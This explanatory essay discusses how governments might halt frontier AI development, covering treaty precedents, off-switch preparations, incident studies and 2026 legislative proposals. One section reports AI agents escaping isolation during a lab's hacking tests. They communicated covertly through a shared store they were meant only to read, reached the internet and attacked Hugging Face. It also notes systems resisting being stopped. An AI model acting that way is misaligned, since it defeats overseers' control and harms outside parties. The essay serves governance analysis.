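In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, ordered the destruction of American stocks and limited future work to defence. He needed no new law, because he was ending the government's own programme. The same was true when Eisenhower stopped nuclear testing. Both decisions had a much firmer legal basis than an order to stop private companies from training AI would have.

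Nixon also gave up relatively little. The United States had nuclear weapons, and his advisers doubted that germ weapons would be much use in a war. Even so, a 1975 Senate investigation revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of shellfish toxin that it should have destroyed under his order.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

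Finke notes that no country has ever used the convention's withdrawal clause. The Soviet Union didn't need to, since it could cheat without leaving. By contrast, the United States withdrew in 2002 from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences that would have been difficult to hide. Careful withdrawal rules are therefore of little use in an AI treaty unless members can also detect secret work.

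Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that a halt needs rules, enforcement and verification, and that each is likely to fail without the others. The convention had clear rules but almost no enforcement or verification. It may have made the United States less safe for a time, because the Soviet programme expanded after the Americans stopped. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in that programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. So a country can honestly halt and still fail to reassure a rival that has no way to check.

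AI falls between the two cases. A large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so it is easier to find than a weapons laboratory disguised as a vaccine factory. Research on better training methods is much more like biological weapons research. An AI treaty that relied on trust to limit this research would repeat the convention's main mistake.

### Order and treaty compared

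| | US executive order | Treaty like the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours to weeks | Probably years. The test ban took nearly five years of talks |
| Coverage | American developers, and others only through controls on exports | All members, with pressure on everyone else |
| Verification | US officials can inspect American sites, but rivals have to trust them | Members inspect each other's chips, but can't fully check research |
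| Legal durability | A court can block it and the next president can revoke it | Needs two-thirds of the Senate and probably new laws, but a president may still be able to withdraw |
| Exit | One government decides, perhaps on political grounds | Rivals have to agree on the evidence without revealing their secrets |
| Risk of abuse | Officials can punish a company they dislike | Two countries could dominate the rest, or use a suspected violation as an excuse for an attack |

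The treaty is better than an executive order on coverage and verification, which matter most if a superintelligence built anywhere endangers everyone. Its advantage in durability is smaller than it might seem, since President George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without a vote in Congress. The treaty's risk of abuse may well be larger, because the draft would set up a permanent system for monitoring chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because they think an uncontrolled race is more likely to leave a few people with unchecked power.

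The treaty's slowness can outweigh these advantages if dangerous systems arrive soon. In the earlier example, a successful halt removed 35 percentage points of existential risk, but a legally doubtful order removed just under 2 on average. If a treaty had a 60% chance of lasting and a 60% chance that people then used the time well, it would remove about 12.6 points on average, but only if countries concluded it in time. The treaty would therefore remove more risk than the order, on average, if the chance of concluding it in time were more than about 14%. These invented figures ignore the dangers that each kind of halt adds. They also favor the order, since a halt in one country would probably remove less risk than a halt in all of them.

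### Could an order lead to a treaty?

A government can use an order to help bring about a treaty, and there is a good precedent for this. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't either. He called this "no substitute for a formal binding treaty" but hoped it would help to bring one about. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty less than two months later. Kennedy's promise carried little risk because it depended on what other countries did, and those countries could see whether he kept it.

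Nixon's decision probably also helped, because the United States could hardly argue for a ban on weapons it was still making. But he gave up the programme before the treaty talks had succeeded, so he could no longer offer to end it in return for inspections. A president who stopped American AI development without conditions would similarly give China much of what it wanted, leaving it with less reason to admit inspectors.

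Time is a bigger problem. If the United States stopped alone and waited for a treaty, it would probably lose its lead of about seven months well before the talks ended. China might then be the country with something to lose from a halt. A one-sided order makes sense as an opening offer for a few months, but it can't cover the whole time needed to negotiate a treaty.

The president's legal powers are strongest over exports and foreign users, so the AI order most likely to survive in court would keep American technology away from foreigners. The June 2026 directive took this form and named Chinese military intelligence as a threat. Another order like it might slow some American developers, but Beijing would see it as a move in the race. An order that restricted American companies and the Pentagon would be a far better invitation to negotiate, but a president would have much less legal authority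 to impose it on the companies.

Scher and colleagues describe one possible slower route. The two governments would first make joint declarations, then set up secure channels and tell each other about large training runs in advance, and only later test inspections and agree on limits. The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 resembles one of the early steps. But with each year this route takes, there are more chips to find and more capable models to monitor.

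Parallel orders could save some of that time. Washington and Beijing could each announce the same six-month limit on training, starting on the same day and lapsing if the other side didn't comply. Each could let the other's inspectors into its largest data centres, using methods that already exist. Neither would have to fall behind while diplomats worked on the harder questions of how to handle research and how to end the limit. The 1958 moratorium shows that such an arrangement can last for years, but also that each government should expect the other to prepare for its collapse.

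## Should governments prepare the power to stop AI before using it?

Governments should probably prepare the power to stop AI now, even if they hope never to use it. Most of the preparations cost far less than a halt, and some may become impossible later. But governments would still have to decide when to stop, and one that waits for proof of danger could act too late.

### The off switch

Barnett and Scher, who want a halt, conceded in 2025 that it did not have enough political support. They therefore asked governments to keep the option open by building an "off switch", their term for a collection of laws, institutions and technical tools for shutting down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. It would have to handle emergencies, such as a model running out of control, and sustain a moratorium for decades.

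People can support an off switch without believing AI threatens human survival, because the same chip records and inspections would help a government that worried only about terrorists or stolen models. Barnett and Scher admit that an authoritarian government might abuse the system, and they rate the danger of a permanent bad regime as medium even under their preferred plan. They hope careful design and shared control between countries would reduce that danger. Part of it exists even if nobody orders a halt, because the monitoring starts as soon as governments build the system.

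### How governments could lose the option

In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Peter Barnett lists 15 developments that could make AI much harder to restrain. Five would be almost impossible to reverse, six would be difficult, and four would be reversible.

| How hard to reverse | Examples |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better training methods, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of its weights |
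| Difficult | Chips spread among too many owners to track, chip production in many more countries, an economy that depends on AI |
| Reversible | AI companies' political influence, governments' refusal to accept inspectors |

A halt is harder to enforce once a dangerous model exists, because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. Inspectors can concentrate on large data centres before then, but afterwards they also have to watch every small cluster that could run the model. Deleting the model would not end the need for this monitoring, because ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone.

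Barnett also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could do much of the work of building a more dangerous one. By that standard, METR's findings on automated research at Anthropic suggest that governments may already be running out of time to prepare.

Barnett recommends that governments:

- find existing AI chips, and require new ones to report their location;
- keep advanced chip production in a few countries;
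- pay for tools that can tell whether chips are training a model or running one;
- make developers report their models' capabilities, safety incidents and stocks of chips;
- begin talks between the United States and China, perhaps by exchanging information about data centres.

Barnett expects these measures to cost relatively little today. That seems right for reporting, but location tracking could cost more. He wants chips that work only if they can securely report their location. Foreign buyers might prefer Chinese chips without this feature, and that would help spread chip production to more countries. Barnett would also encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips. Inspectors could then find the chips more easily, but a few cloud companies would have more say over who can use them.

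Barnett's most important claim is that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. Researchers don't know how many untracked chips are too many, and they can't tell what a model will be able to do before they train it. This uncertainty is a good reason to prepare early, but it is also a problem for anyone who wants to prepare without stopping yet, because a government with the power to stop AI still wouldn't know when to use it.

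### Too early or too late?

People who want to delay a pause hope to use stronger models for alignment research and to save their country's lead for later. Some also fear that if a government stops AI development and no danger becomes apparent, the public may not believe the next warning.

People who want to pause sooner reply that stopping takes time, especially if China has to agree, and that models would keep improving during the talks. They also argue that a first pause would leave behind trained officials and working procedures, and would show voters that governments can control the technology.

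The Covid-19 pandemic supports both sides. Governments learned how to develop and distribute vaccines quickly, but lockdowns left many people opposed to similar measures in future. If existing products stayed on sale, a halt to frontier training would affect daily life much less than a lockdown, so most resistance would probably come from companies and investors.

Whether an early attempt helps depends on how likely it is to go well. Suppose that a government will need a serious pause in three years, and that the pause has a 30% chance of working if nobody has tried one before. A successful trial raises this to 60%, while a botched one lowers it to 10%. (All these numbers are invented.) If g is the chance that the trial goes well, the trial is worthwhile if

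**0.6g + 0.1(1 − g) > 0.3, which means g > 40%**

A short pause with broad support and a fixed end might pass this test. An order that a court strikes down after a few weeks would probably count as a botched trial.

Officials also need practice because people often fail to stop something even when they have a way to do it. Perez describes a man who fell on an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026 and got caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Professional training doesn't always help, since pilots abort only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require it.

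Governments could practise halting AI development without ordering a real pause. For example, several developers could suspend their training runs for a day and show inspectors that they had done so. This would test communication and monitoring with little disruption, but it would not test whether a company would obey an order it strongly opposed.

### What a stopping power has to specify

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, argues that stopping AI is mostly a matter of designing institutions, which the image of a kill switch hides. The law has to settle what can physically be stopped, who may order a stop, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts.

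Perez wants emergency orders to name the activity that must stop, give reasons, and limit the disruption to other users. An order would expire after a short period unless the government showed again that it was necessary. It would also state the conditions for resuming work and who could certify that a company had met them. The company could ask for a prompt review. The June 2026 directive met few of these standards.

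Existing rules rarely meet them either. Perez surveyed 40 laws, technical standards and company policies on AI, and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything. Just three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide a way to stop an AI system while it is running. No American AI law gives an official that power. In their safety policies, the leading developers promise at most to delay or withhold a model, and include no procedure for halting one already in use.

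The rules also tend to assume that a system has one place where someone can switch it off. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, has at least six such places: the model, its connections to other software, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the power supply. Different companies often control these places. If the model's owner stops the model from producing new instructions, other programs may still carry out earlier ones.

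Another weakness is that most of the rules let the company judge whether the danger is serious enough. Only two, from South Korea and Vietnam, have a risk-based trigger that doesn't depend on the company's judgement.

### What the incident record shows

Perez also studied 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Two language models from different companies coded each case, and Perez settled the difficult disagreements. Excluding cases in which AI was incidental left 1,213.

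In 972 of the cases, about 80%, nobody stopped the system while it was doing harm. A stop was available but unused in 340 of these. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something needed for it was missing, and in 506 of those it was legal authority, not technology. Companies, agencies and courts made most of the 241 successful stops, while built-in technical controls accounted for only 32.

The impression from these figures that governments mainly need new laws depends heavily on Perez's choice to classify deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. But for systems that act with little supervision, the missing element was technical in 30 of the 35 cases where a stop was possible but absent. Even these cases are weak evidence about frontier AI, because 23 of the 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents. A system resisted being stopped in only two of the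 1,213 incidents.

The study is more useful as a warning that harmful systems usually keep running than as a guide to existential risk. It also concerns systems already in use. Stopping a training run is different, and in some ways easier, because one company controls the chips and nobody is using the unfinished model yet.

### The OpenAI incident as a test

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a better test of how a power to stop AI might work. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. According to Perez, it ran about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents found a way to communicate through a shared store of software that they were meant to read but not change. They set up a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. They then reached the internet, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

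Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

An official with the power to switch off any American model would have struggled to use that power during those four days, because nobody knew which model to switch off. A ban on releasing new models wouldn't have helped either, since the test took place inside the company. Better records of what agents do, and a duty to report escapes immediately, would have been more useful. California law gives developers up to 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state office that receives the report can't order the developer to stop the model.

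A limit on training might have prevented the incident if it had stopped OpenAI from building such capable models, but a government would have had to impose it before seeing this evidence. The incident therefore supports both sides of the timing dispute. Officials got a warning without a catastrophe, but the warning came from models that a cautious government might not have allowed.

OpenAI faced a similar decision in August, when it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the company's highest risk category for hacking. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and moved the model to isolated test environments, but continued developing it. This targeted stop shows that a company can restrict dangerous uses of a model without abandoning it, although OpenAI itself decided what had to stop.

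### The proposals of 2026

A week after OpenAI disclosed the July incident, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly supports the request, which is for preparation and not an immediate slowdown. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that the employees turned to Washington because no company thinks it can risk slowing down alone.

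Politicians responded quickly. Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, cited the escaped agents and called for mandatory rules. In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws asked developers to agree immediately on a framework for pacing their work.

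Others have made more specific proposals, which differ greatly in what they would stop and who would decide.

| Proposal | Who would decide | What could stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Governments, once the tools exist | Nothing yet | A request |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | The Secretary of Homeland Security | AI systems in operation, after an incident | In committee |
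| Sanders–Casar bill, September | Congress | Superintelligence and advanced AI development | Not law |
| California order, September | Nobody yet | Possibly the most advanced models | A feasibility study |
| White House accord, September | The companies | Nothing | Signed, but voluntary |
| Amodei's plan, November | The US government | Risky training runs | A proposal, plus a waiting period at Anthropic |
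| Altman and Brockman's limits, November | AI developers, by agreement | Development past an agreed capability level | A proposal |

The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest to what Perez recommends. It would require large developers to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off particular users, and shut the whole system down. After a defined incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to take these steps. A developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get a decision within five days, but would have to obey in the meantime. It could then appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington. However, Perez notes that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming work. The bill also covers AI developers but not the companies that own the servers and chips. It allows an order only after an incident, which would be too late for a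 model that could escape permanently.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further. It would outlaw superintelligence and AI with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a federal AI department. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that it would reach existing systems. Townhall's *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) favours regulation and better security instead. A ban passed by Congress would have a far stronger legal basis than an executive halt, but it would face the same problem of foreign competition unless other countries joined. In November, Casar prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. This would affect less of the industry, but inspectors would have to work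 out how much of a company's research its models were doing.

California and the White House have so far promised much less. The Express Tribune's *Newsom signs order on AI 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom told officials to study whether a mandatory kill switch was feasible. Two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down models and training runs. The White House accord, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September, recommends four layers of internal and external checks but has no provision for stopping a model. Trump called it "morally binding." The Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reports that he announced a task force of that name a few days later, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It could become the office that coordinates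 a stop, but creating it gave the president no new legal power.

### What the companies propose

Anthropic's position has moved from preparation towards restraint. In June, Amodei wrote that policies meant to preserve options, such as transparency laws and export controls, were "not enough". Anthropic's framework from the same month, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would let the government block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, though it warns against overly broad powers. By contrast, OpenAI's plan at the time relied on an evaluator that could not block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that most of the institutions OpenAI's plan needed did not exist yet.

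Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes giving the government power to block risky training. Amodei also wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, although he opposes a general pause. Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) reports that Amodei's company, Anthropic, will wait 14 days and has delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Even a 90-day wait is shorter than the average American lead over China, which is seven months, so the United States could probably wait that long once without losing its lead. Repeated waits would be riskier unless Chinese developers waited too.

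Limiting AI capabilities directly was already a major topic in October at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, according to *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI took up the idea on 30 November. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. But companies would have a strong interest in declaring their safeguards adequate, and nobody has a reliable way to measure how far a model exceeds human ability.

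The most useful parts of these proposals would work well together. Congress could give an agency the emergency power in the AI Kill Switch Act, extend it to dangerous training runs as Amodei suggests, and add the time limits and restart conditions that Perez wants. The agency would still need Barnett's measures for finding chips, because it can't stop a training run it doesn't know about.

### Should resilience come first?

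Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, would instead give priority to reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of human and organisational change will determine when most of the effects arrive. They take seriously the possibility of AI that automates AI research, without assuming that it would lead to superintelligence.

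The July incident is good evidence for resilience, since Hugging Face's own defences stopped an attack that no regulator could have traced in time. Perez also recommends preparing for stops that fail. Hospitals and utilities would have to keep a minimum service going without AI, and some actions, such as large money transfers, would be delayed so that a person could cancel them.

Resilience can't replace the power to stop AI if a superintelligence could kill everyone, because no one would be left to recover. But it does make that power easier to use. Officials will hesitate to switch off a model that hospitals and power companies depend on, and Barnett lists this kind of dependence among the developments that could close the window. If those services have tested ways to work without the model, a mistaken order does less damage, so officials can act on weaker evidence.
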